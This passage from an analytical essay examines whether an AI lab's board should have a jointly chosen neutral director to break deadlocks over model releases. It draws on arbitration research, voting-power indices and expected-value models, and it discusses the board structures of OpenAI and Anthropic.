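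The academic members of the Biedenkopf commission, an expert panel, had similarly concluded in 2006 that the research did not support the belief that co-determination damages companies. The employers' representatives refused to endorse the recommendations.

None of the six studies tests the effect of a neutral member, because they all cover boards on which the chair's casting vote lets shareholders outvote employees who demand too much. That gives shareholders less reason to fear a hold-up. They have no such guarantee on a coal and steel board. The findings make it less plausible that employee directors are harmful in themselves, but investors cannot learn from them what happens when shareholders lack the deciding vote.

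It would be hard to detect anything but a very large effect in a separate study of companies with neutral members, because there are fewer than 25 of them and most are exposed to the same swings in coal and steel prices. Share prices, a common measure in this research, would not be available for all of them. ArcelorMittal Bremen, for example, is a subsidiary and a private limited company, so it has no share price of its own. Profits could also fail to reflect much of a neutral member's work. If the neutral member persuades the managers to close one plant instead of another at the same cost, different people lose their jobs, but the accounts may look no different.

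## What counts as neutral, and whom joint choice selects

A lab that copied the German seat would have to decide what "neutral" means. The word can mean that a person has no ties to either side, that she has no stake in the outcome, that her views lie midway between the two sides, or only that both sides accept her. The German rules cover ties, stakes and acceptance, but not views.

Suppose the lab in the invented dispute over six weeks of testing is considering three candidates for its eleventh director. A retired judge has never worked for an AI company and owns no shares in one, so she has no ties and no stake. But she has written that nobody should release a more capable model for ten years, which puts her well outside the range of opinion on the board. A former engineer at the lab thinks the commercial directors are hasty and the safety directors timid, so his views are about midway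 between theirs, but he owns $4 million of the lab's stock. All ten directors would gladly have the third candidate, a professional mediator who has settled the lab's disputes with its staff for years, but the lab is her biggest client.

If a model could cause a catastrophe, everyone alive has a stake in whether the lab releases it, so the neutral member cannot have "no stake." At most, a rule can require that the neutral member stand to gain or lose only in ways that the general public does.

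A company's charter can bar candidates with certain ties or financial stakes, and the company can check for these in employment records and share registers. It can't screen for views this way, because candidates can hide or change them. Joint choice is a way around this problem, because each side judges the candidates' views for itself and objects to any candidate whose views it fears.

### Whom two opposed sides choose

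Unions and employers face a similar choice when they hire an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds them both. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, modelled a common procedure in which the parties get a list of three names and each may strike one. Candidates may be biased towards plaintiffs or defendants, and the parties know only how likely each bias is for each candidate. Each party strikes the candidate most likely to favour its opponent, and the one between them hears the case. If the parties can't see past rulings, this gives more correct decisions than drawing a name at random.

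Arbitrators who want more work have to stay acceptable to both sides. Ashenfelter (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior*, argued that the usual selection process should therefore make arbitrators' decisions "statistically exchangeable", meaning roughly that the parties can expect the same spread of awards whoever they hire. On this account, arbitrators avoid extreme rulings and try to predict what their colleagues would have decided. Marburger (1994), in *Is Exchangeable Arbitrator Behavior Necessarily Deliberate?*, objected that awards could look alike even if no arbitrator was trying to avoid being vetoed by one of the parties. That seems right, since competent people who apply the same standards to the same facts will often agree.

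The theory does not apply very well to a lab. It requires many arbitrators and many cases, and a lab would have only one neutral member, with no peers whose decisions she could match. The closest substitute would be other labs' decisions about similar models. A neutral member who followed those would be safe from criticism, but she would only be repeating the industry's habits.

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, tested selection procedures in a laboratory. They had 158 students play 40 rounds each, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Each pair had to select one of five options, which were worth $1, 75 cents, 50 cents, 25 cents or nothing to each player, and the two players valued the options differently.

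Seventy of the students used "veto-rank", a procedure common among arbitration agencies. Each player secretly strikes two options and ranks the other three, and the surviving option with the best combined rank wins. The other 88 used "shortlisting", which the researchers invented. One player picks three options and the other chooses from those three. An outcome counted as bad if it was among either player's bottom two options or if another option would have been better for both players.

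| Players' preferences | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed over the top two options only | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| One player's favourite is the other's last choice, otherwise mixed | 21% | 10% |

When preferences were completely opposed, only the middle option could avoid a bad outcome. It won 73% of the time under veto-rank and 82% under shortlisting. Among students who faced this case late in the session, after practicing on the others, it won nearly 90% of the time under both methods. So the middle candidate usually wins when real people choose, at least once they understand the rules.

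Under veto-rank, no more than half the students struck and ranked options honestly, and in the last case in the table only 26% did. A player who expects the other side to strike a bad candidate has no reason to waste a strike on him, and if both players think this way, the bad candidate may survive. Under shortlisting, when both players had the same second choice and the first player greedily left it off the list, the second sometimes retaliated by picking an option that was worse for both of them. Directors who have been quarrelling for a year might well retaliate in the same way.

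De Clippel and colleagues also looked at New Jersey's records of disputes between public employers and unions from 1985 to 1996, and found that the two sides often struck the same names. Arbitrators differ in fees, expertise and speed, and neither side wants a slow and expensive one. Joint choice therefore removes some people for being bad at the job as well as for favouring one side. It probably also favours obscure candidates, because someone who has never published an opinion on releasing AI models gives neither side a reason to strike her.

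### Five candidates and their tolerance for risk

In a hypothetical example, the lab's ten directors have a list of five candidates who differ only in how much risk they would accept. The most cautious would approve a release if the chance of serious harm was no more than 0.1%. The others would accept up to 0.3%, 0.7%, 2% and 5%. The two groups take turns striking names from the list, as in some arbitration cases.

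The commercial directors strike the 0.1% candidate and the safety directors strike the 5% candidate. Then the commercial directors strike the 0.3% candidate and the safety directors strike the 2% candidate. The 0.7% candidate gets the seat.

Neither group could have done better than the candidate who accepts 0.7%. The safety directors can rule out anyone who accepts more by striking the 2% and 5% candidates, and the commercial directors can rule out anyone who accepts less by striking the 0.1% and 0.3% candidates.

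The result depends on who writes the list. If the lab's managers drop the 0.1% candidate and add someone who would accept 10%, each group still has two strikes, but the 2% candidate is now the one left. Klement and Neeman similarly conclude that if one party picks the agency and its list of arbitrators favors that party, striking names can't remove the bias unless only the other party may strike.

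Nothing in the procedure suggests that 0.7% is the right level of risk. The right level depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and how much good the model would do, and the directors' opinions don't change any of that. If the harm is the death of a large number of people, even 0.1% may be much too high, in which case all five candidates are wrong. Most of the people at risk have no seat on the board, so both groups could easily be too lenient.

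Compromising between safety and revenue would also be against the rules at OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by AI policy groups, considers this the most important concession that the attorneys general won. A commercial director could still argue that a quick release would serve the mission because access to the model benefits humanity, but not that the company would otherwise lose customers and profits to a rival.

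Defenders of the midpoint can reply that nobody needs to think it is right. The right level can't be proven, and without a neutral member the lab will get one group's level or the other's, depending on the default outcome. If the right level is 5%, the 0.7% candidate is about seven times too strict, but the 0.1% candidate is fifty times too strict. If the right level is 0.1%, the 0.7% candidate is seven times too lenient and the 5% candidate fifty times. Picking the middle candidate gives up the chance of being exactly right but avoids the biggest mistakes.

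This is a decent argument, but it assumes that the right level lies between the two groups, and that being seven times too strict is about as bad as being seven times too lenient. The second assumption may be roughly true when the choice is between delaying a product and releasing a slightly embarrassing one, but it is clearly false when the harm would be irreversible. A lab that took such harm seriously should want someone more cautious than the middle candidate.

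The example also leaves out a large part of the neutral member's job, which is to estimate the risk before comparing it with what she would accept. Two people who would both accept a 0.7% risk will vote differently if one estimates 0.2% from the test results and the other estimates 3%. Each group can strike candidates whose attitudes it dislikes, but this does little to find the person who is best at reading test results.

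### Sides that stop conceding

A standing tiebreaker also changes how the other ten directors treat each other. In ordinary arbitration the arbitrator can impose any terms she likes, and critics say she tends to split the difference. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984) discusses their complaint that this "chills" bargaining, because it gives both sides a reason to stick to extreme positions.

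Suppose the safety directors want twelve weeks of testing, the commercial directors want none, and everyone expects the referee to choose the halfway point. The lab will test for six weeks. If the safety directors come down to eight, the lab will test for only four. Each week they concede shortens the testing by half a week, so they concede nothing, and for the same reason neither do the commercial directors.

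It is not clear that arbitrators behave like this. Klement and Neeman reviewed the research and found mixed evidence in early studies and no support in more recent ones. In any case, a neutral director can't split the difference with her vote, because she can only vote for or against a motion. Her position is closer to that of an arbitrator in final-offer arbitration, who has to pick one side's offer as it stands.

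That rule rewards moderation. If the neutral member privately thinks five weeks is about right, no testing is closer to her view than twelve weeks, so the safety directors lose if they propose twelve. If they propose nine instead, the commercial directors have to offer at least two to win her vote. Each side has a reason to keep moving towards what it thinks she will accept, and they may well settle on five weeks without needing her vote.

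A lab should be wary of judging its neutral director by counting how often each side wins. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1984) examined pay disputes between police unions and public employers. The unions won a high proportion of final-offer cases, but the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in ordinary arbitration. The unions seem to have won so often because they were more afraid of losing and asked for less, and pay rises were lower on average than under ordinary arbitration. If a neutral director sides with the safety directors in eight votes out of ten, the safety directors may have put forward the more reasonable motions.

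The other common worry is that the two sides will come to rely on the neutral member, which labour economists call the narcotic effect. A commercial director who agrees to six weeks of testing has to defend the deal to investors, but if she loses the vote instead, she can blame the neutral member. After a few such votes, both sides may stop trying to agree.

German coal and steel boards have a reputation for unanimous votes and don't seem to have developed this habit. But a lab might have a disputed release every few weeks. Research on arbitration helps little here, because most of the early work was about arbitrators. In *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, Bloom and Cavanagh (1987) were still urging economists to study the negotiators as well.

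### Reappointment and independence

A neutral member who hopes for a second term has a reason to vote against her own judgement. Klement and Neeman show that even an honest arbitrator can have such a reason. In their model, an arbitrator can hear at most two cases, earns a fee for each, and values each correct decision at 1. The parties can see how she ruled in the first case before they decide whether to strike her from the second.

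Suppose people suspect her of favouring employers, and in her first case the employer should win. If she rules for the employer, the next union will reject her, and her correct decision is worth 1. If she rules for the worker, she removes the suspicion and gets a second case, which she can decide correctly, for a total of 1 plus the fee. So she makes the wrong decision, and the larger the fee, the more arbitrators will do the same. An evenly balanced record may therefore be a sign of bad decisions.

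The same could happen at a lab. Suppose a neutral member has voted to release the last two models, and the safety directors have begun to say she is on the other side. A third model does well in tests, but her term ends in the spring and she needs the safety directors' votes to stay, so she votes to hold the model back. Arbitration agencies can deal with this by keeping past rulings secret, but a board can't, because the ten other directors see how she votes.

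A single term without reappointment would remove the temptation. In the model, unbiased arbitrators always decide their last case correctly. But the lab would lose the director just when she had learned the job, and the two groups would have to agree on someone new. Lower pay would also help, because she would have little reason to let the prospect of reappointment influence her, and the groups could then safely judge her by her record. But it would also put off some candidates, and there may not be many to start with.

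### Who could fill the seat

OpenAI appointed three directors in 2026 whose backgrounds show how hard it is to find someone neutral in every sense. They are examples of the people a leading lab recruits, though OpenAI did not appoint any of them to break ties, and nobody presented them as neutral between two camps.

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July and sit on the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince runs the financial company BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people.

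Their companies are also OpenAI customers, and according to Not For Private Gain they are significant enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. It is unclear which way this would push their votes. A bank may want a better model quickly, but it could lose a lot from one that leaks its customers' data or makes its systems easier to break into. Still, most of the public doesn't share these interests.

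Such ties were normal on OpenAI's boards. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors then serving had commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and another director runs one of OpenAI's major customers. The agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. A lab that wanted a credible neutral member would have to give that decision to someone else, or at least to both groups.

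Paul Christiano, who joined in September, is a very different case. He sits on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions and can delay a model release. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit alignment research centre. In replies to questions about his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he has no OpenAI equity. Some readers had asked whether OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff would leave him free to criticise the company, and he confirmed that he had signed it.

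Christiano's views are public and far from the middle. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

By mid-November he was more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a podcast the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft, which could take six to twelve months of work or more. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people agreed with him.

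The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since one is for loss of control and the other for an AI takeover, and he had warned in September that his numbers were not stable. But he pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. A good neutral member should change her mind when the evidence changes, so two groups that pick someone for her moderate views in September can't count on her still being moderate in November.

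Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. The announcement of his appointment ends with a note about recusal, which is easy to misread because it applies to his government role. The OpenAI Foundation states that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will step aside from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

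The note covers his government job, where he will stay out of anything to do with OpenAI and out of tests of any company's models, including its rivals'. It does not limit what he can vote on at OpenAI, where recusal from all OpenAI matters would leave a committee member with no work. The recusal protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but it does not make him neutral on OpenAI's board and evidently was not meant to.

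All three might well be eligible under rules like the German ones. Christiano left OpenAI's staff five years ago and owns no shares. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI, which is probably not a "significant economic interest" in it. Joint choice would be a much harder test. Commercial directors would have an obvious reason to reject Christiano, who wants labs to stop improving their algorithms, and safety directors could object to Vélez and Vince, whose companies are large customers. Safety directors might not support Christiano either. One AI safety researcher said he was "sad and disappointed" in response to Christiano's statement, though another commenter thought the role defensible.

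The candidates most likely to be chosen jointly would come from outside the field, such as a retired aviation regulator or an official who used to approve new drugs. They have made similar decisions before, and few of them have worked for a lab or taken a public position on its models. But they would have to learn what a model's test results mean, and the people best placed to teach them work for the lab's managers, who may want the model released. A neutral member from outside the field would therefore need her own technical staff. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though its safety committee was made up entirely of part-time board members.

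## What a single deciding vote changes

A neutral member replaces the default outcome of a tie with her own choice, so which side she helps depends on the default. In the invented dispute over six weeks of testing, the board split five to five. If the lab's managers need the board's approval for every release, the tie blocks this release, but if they can release models unless the board stops them, the tie allows it.

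| | Release needs the board's approval | Release goes ahead unless the board stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie, no neutral member | No release | Release |
| Neutral member sides with the commercial directors | Release | Release |
| Neutral member sides with the safety directors | No release | No release |
| Who can gain from adding her | Commercial directors only | Safety directors only |

A motion needs six votes with or without the neutral member. Under the approval rule, she can therefore give the commercial directors the sixth vote they lack, but she can't make a release harder to approve. The safety directors can block every release on their own until she joins, and after that they need her to agree with them. Under the other rule, the safety directors lack the sixth vote, so she can only help them.

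A safety director at a lab with the approval rule should therefore hesitate to accept even a wise neutral member. She might still want one to end a feud that is driving staff away, but on releases her side can only lose. The default may also differ between decisions at the same lab. If managers need approval to release a model but not to start training one, the same neutral member could help the commercial directors with releases and the safety directors with training.

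*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) distinguishes the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The formulas for both, given in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002), start by counting a bloc's "swings", the combinations of the other blocs' votes in which that bloc's vote decides the result. The bloc's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of combinations of all the blocs' votes in which the motion passes. Its power to initiate action is its number of swings divided by the number of combinations in which the motion fails.

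Two blocs of five can vote in four combinations, and a motion passes only when both vote yes. Either bloc could then defeat it by changing its vote, so each has a power to prevent action of 1. In one of the three combinations where the motion fails, each bloc could make it pass by changing its vote. Adding the neutral member gives eight combinations, and the motion passes in four. Each bloc has two swings, because its vote decides the result whenever the other bloc and the neutral member disagree, which can happen in two ways.

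| | Two blocs of five | Two blocs of five and a neutral member |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's power to prevent action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each group's power to initiate action | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of combinations in which a motion passes | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The numbers change equally for both groups, but the practical effect on each depends on what "action" means. The safety directors lose half of their power to prevent a release if "action" means releasing a model, while the commercial directors lose half of their power to prevent a stop if it means stopping a release.

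Leech recounts an example from Coleman of farmers whose land adjoins a stream. Any one of them can decide to pollute it, but stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote. A lab whose chief executive can release models alone is in much the same position, because one person can start a release but stopping it takes six directors. A neutral member makes those six votes easier to get, though a rule requiring approval before a release would help the safety directors more.

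### How much power the eleventh vote carries

The neutral member has one vote in eleven, or 9%, but a member's share of the votes often doesn't reflect its power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two can pass a motion, so the smallest member, like the largest, needs only one ally.

The best-known measure of this kind of power comes from Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, voters join the supporters of a motion one at a time, and the voter who brings the total up to the number required is "pivotal". A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

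The lab's board has blocs of 5, 5 and 1, and a motion needs six votes. The blocs can join a coalition in six orders. No bloc has six votes alone, but any two have at least six, so the second bloc to join is always pivotal. Each bloc comes second in two of the six orders, which gives each an index of one third. By this measure, the neutral member has as much power as the bloc of five commercial directors.

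A casting vote distributes power very differently from a neutral member, with whom neither side can pass a motion alone. In *Volkswagen vs. Porsche*, Kirstein (2009) analysed the supervisory board that Porsche's holding company planned to have after taking over Volkswagen, with six shareholder members and three members from each company's workforce. Using a related index, he found that a casting vote for the shareholder members would give them all the power if they voted together, because they could then pass any motion without the workforce members.

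The one-third figure is an average over alliances that may never form, because the index gives equal weight to every order in which directors could join, including those where the commercial and safety directors join first and second. If the two groups always oppose each other on releases, the neutral member decides every release, but her vote doesn't change the result on anything they agree about. Napel and Coleman both caution that power calculated from the rules is not enough to predict how a vote will go.

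Her power also depends on the other ten voting with their groups. If they each voted by an independent coin flip instead, they would tie about 25% of the time, because 252 of the 1,024 ways ten directors can vote yes or no have five votes on each side. Every other director would have the same chance of facing a tie among the remaining ten, so the neutral seat would have no special power.

Real boards presumably fall between random voting and strict bloc voting. If two opposed sides have five directors each, and each director independently votes against their own side one time in ten, the vote ties 46% of the time. Even quite loyal groups would therefore settle more than half of their disputes without the neutral member.

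A single independent director can change the balance. Kirstein mentions Ferdinand Piëch, the chairman of Volkswagen's supervisory board, who missed a meeting but submitted a sealed vote that gave the employees a victory over his own side. Suppose one of the lab's commercial directors starts voting independently. The five safety directors now need the support of only one of three parties: the independent director, the neutral member or the other four commercial directors. All three must unite to pass anything against the safety directors. The safety directors' index rises from one third to one half, and the other three parties get one sixth each.

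The neutral member has lost half of her power, although her seat has not changed. The four loyal commercial directors together now have no more power than their former ally has alone. Each group therefore has a strong reason to keep its members voting together, perhaps by agreeing on a position before the meeting.

Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues (2011), in *Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom*, applied indices of this kind to Germany's largest listed companies. They argue that employees with a third of the seats have more influence when the other members represent many different shareholders than when they represent a single owner. They also note that a large group may have no real power and that a single seat can have a lot. A lab can therefore learn little about a neutral member's importance from the number of seats on each side unless it also looks at how the directors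 vote.

### One person's judgement

If ten directors vote as everyone expects, only the eleventh vote adds information about the model. Suppose each director, judging independently, could tell a safe model from a dangerous one 80% of the time. A majority of eleven such directors would be right nearly 99% of the time, because six of them would rarely be wrong at once. If ten of them instead vote as two opposed blocs of five, the neutral member's vote decides the outcome, so the board is right only 80% of the time.

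The real loss is smaller than that. Directors read the same test reports from the same engineers, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority of eleven would not be right 99% of the time. The ten can also still influence the result by argument, although the neutral member alone decides it. For example, a safety director who finds a gap in the tests can explain it to her before she votes.

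*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models two people who review good and bad projects and sometimes misjudge them. Requiring both to approve a project leads to more good projects being rejected, while requiring only one approval leads to more bad ones being accepted. If each group of directors is treated as one reviewer, a lab with the approval rule needs both groups to say yes, and a lab that releases by default needs only one.

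When a decision is split, Sah and Stiglitz advise accepting the project if its expected value is positive and rejecting it otherwise, which would be a fixed rule for all ties. A neutral member adds a third review, which the lab uses only when the first two disagree, and she can accept some split projects and reject others. Whether this improves on a fixed rule depends on how often she is wrong and how serious her mistakes are.

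### What a wrong decision costs

To make the comparison concrete, suppose a safe release is worth 1 unit and 3% of the models that divide the board are dangerous. Suppose also that the neutral member correctly judges 80% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones.

Out of 100 disputed models, 97 are safe, and the neutral director releases 77.6 of those on average, along with 0.6 of the three dangerous ones. If a safe release gains 1 unit and a dangerous one loses 50, following her vote yields 0.776 − 0.3 = 0.476 units per model. Permanent deadlock, in which no disputed model is released, yields 0, so the lab does better with her.

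If a dangerous release causes a loss of 200 units, following her yields 0.776 − 1.2 = −0.424, and deadlock is better. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but the losses from her rare mistakes now outweigh the gains from all her correct decisions. The break-even loss is about 129 units.

Under the other default, the alternative to following her is to release every model that divides the board. The table compares all three policies.

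| Cost of a dangerous release | Release every disputed model | Follow the neutral member | Release no disputed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.746 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.53 | 0.476 | 0 |
| 200 | −5.03 | −0.424 | 0 |

With these numbers, letting the neutral member decide is better than releasing everything or releasing nothing when a dangerous release does between about 8 and 129 units of harm. Below that range, releasing everything is better because she holds back too many safe models, and above it, releasing nothing is better because she lets too many dangerous ones through. At 200 units, she is still a great improvement for a lab that would otherwise release everything, but a mistake for one that would otherwise release nothing.

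The break-even cost depends heavily on the share of disputed models that are dangerous. Directors probably divide more often over risky models than harmless ones, so this share could be well above the share among all models. If it is 10% instead of 3%, the break-even cost falls from 129 to 36.

A more accurate neutral member raises the break-even point, though perhaps not by enough. If the harm from a dangerous release is 200 times the value of an ordinary launch, she would have to be right about 86% of the time to match a policy of never releasing. If it is 1,000 times, she would have to be right about 97% of the time. The harm might well be far greater than that if a dangerous release could kill a large number of people, and it's hard to believe that anyone reading test reports could be accurate enough.

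The kind of mistake the neutral member makes matters more than the number. Suppose she approves only half of the safe models and 1% of the dangerous ones. She is right 51% of the time, but if approving a dangerous model loses 200 times what approving a safe one gains, her expected value is 0.485 − 0.06 = 0.425, compared with −0.424 for the member who is right 80% of the time. A lab with a lot to lose should therefore look for someone who seldom approves a dangerous model, even if she often rejects safe ones, though the commercial directors would have good reason to strike her from the list.

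Ten independent judges would be better than two blocs, but a narrow vote would still be weak evidence. If eleven equally skilled directors vote six to five for release, the five objections cancel out five of the approvals. The one remaining approval is no stronger evidence than the neutral member's vote alone. So at a cost of 200, a six-to-five vote would not justify a release, but a seven-to-four vote would.

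*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows more generally how the best number of approvals depends on the projects and the reviewers. A committee should require more approvals when bad projects are more common or do more damage, and can require fewer when its members are much more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

### When a tie only delays the release

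A tie under the approval rule usually delays the model for an unknown time, because the board can vote again next month, after more tests or a change of directors. We have assumed so far that a tie blocks the model permanently, which is rarely realistic. A delay has drawbacks, but the board may also learn something from it.

Suppose the neutral member can decide on a release now or wait six weeks for more test results. Waiting would raise her accuracy from 80% to 95%, but it would reduce the value of a safe release by a tenth because some customers would sign with a rival.

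| | Dangerous release costs 50 | Dangerous release costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral member decides now | 0.476 | −0.424 |
| She decides after six weeks, and the tests raise her accuracy to 95% | 0.754 | 0.529 |
| She decides after six weeks, and the tests teach her nothing | 0.398 | −0.502 |
| The lab never releases | 0 | 0 |

If the tests are informative, waiting is better than either deciding now or never releasing. At a cost of 50, this holds until the delay destroys about 40% of the value of a safe release. If the tests are uninformative, waiting only loses the lab some customers. The commercial and safety directors in the invented dispute disagree about how informative the tests are and how much value the delay would destroy. The neutral member would have to estimate both, as well as the danger of the model.

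The neutral director also affects how long a delay lasts. Under the approval rule, if all the commercial directors want to release, a tie without her lasts until one of the five safety directors is satisfied. With her on the board, the delay also ends if she is satisfied first, so she can shorten it but not lengthen it. If models are released by default, a tie causes no delay, but she can create one by voting with the safety directors.

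Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Sophisticated attackers might steal a model or use a foreign one, while many defenders of computer systems can't. A long delay could therefore hurt the defenders more than the attackers it targets.

In the baseline of Commey's model, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. They imply that about 10% of attackers and 8% of defenders would have a substitute after six weeks, rising to 61% and 50% after a year. A tie that lasted a year would therefore end up holding back only about 39% of attackers, compared with about 90% for a six-week delay.

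In the invented dispute, a rival released a comparable model a few days ago, so people who want to misuse such a model may already have one. If so, the extra six weeks would do little to prevent misuse. But the lab could still use that time to find dangers specific to its own model, such as a tendency to leak users' data, which customers would face only if the lab released the model.

Commey's model also includes a one-time loss for releases that nobody can take back. A lab cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, but if it hosts the model on its own computers, it can withdraw access when something goes wrong. A mistaken hosted release therefore does less harm, at least if the lab notices in time. The same neutral member could be reliable enough to decide on hosted releases but not on downloadable ones.

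A lab also has options between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a lab that chooses when attackers and defenders of software each get a new AI model. Defenders get a head start only if they receive it first, because an immediate public release equips both sides at once and an embargo leaves both with the previous generation. The best length for the head start balances the protection it gives against what the lab loses by delaying the public release.

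A panel of language models estimated the models' abilities, so the figures are fairly rough, but there is a real example of the benefit. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview publicly, the browser maker Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

If the board ties on a public release, neither attackers nor defenders get the model, unless the managers can give defenders early access without the board's approval. If five commercial directors want to launch immediately and five safety directors want more tests, the two sides may never propose releasing the model to defenders early. A neutral member who can only break ties on other people's motions couldn't choose that option. She would need the right to propose her own motions, which German neutral members have.

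## Who holds the votes at AI labs, and who breaks a tie now

No leading American AI lab has a board split evenly between commercial and safety directors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, comes closest, because two separate bodies elect its directors. In October 2026, shortly before it went public, an empty seat left its board with three directors elected by an independent trust and three elected by shareholders. Its charter let the chief executive break ties. One nonprofit chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and founders control the shareholder vote at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

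### The two bodies that elect Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

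| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
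| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a claim on profits, so the right to profits is largely separate from voting power. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but neither has a general vote. The founders' single share outvotes all Class A shares combined, and any four of the seven founders can decide its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

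The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three, which in practice means the founders choose those three. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns that these two powers are not percentages of the same vote, so they can't be added together or compared by size. The founders can win every general shareholder vote and still choose only three of the seven directors.

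The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting investors earn a profit. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors gradually, as time passed and the company raised money. Zinner dates its right to elect four directors to February 2026.

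Four trustees were serving when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. The fourth, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, was appointed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

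The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that another party controls. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of its directors. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

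This probably does not produce a safety camp of four and a commercial camp of three. The three trust-elected directors known by name in October were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The founders, meanwhile, present themselves as guardians of the company's mission. A dispute over six weeks of testing could easily divide both groups.

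The two groups also choose their directors separately, with one possible exception. Zinner and Sharma (2026) mention in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Anthropic's board would resemble a small German coal and steel board only if that approval has to come from the founders or from directors they elected. It would then have three directors from the trust, three from the founders and a seventh whom both must accept, although only the trust could propose the seventh.

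### An empty seat and a casting vote

The rules before the listing are clearer. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from 7 October (loops, 2026), examined the charter then in force. Common stockholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela to the board. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

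That left three directors on each side. If they tied, the chief executive had the casting vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could pass or defeat any motion over the objections of the other three. Kreps's resignation left the trust with three directors. If each group voted as a bloc, every contested vote would then tie three to three and the chief executive would decide it for his own side, giving that side control of the board. The trust could have regained control by filling the empty seat.

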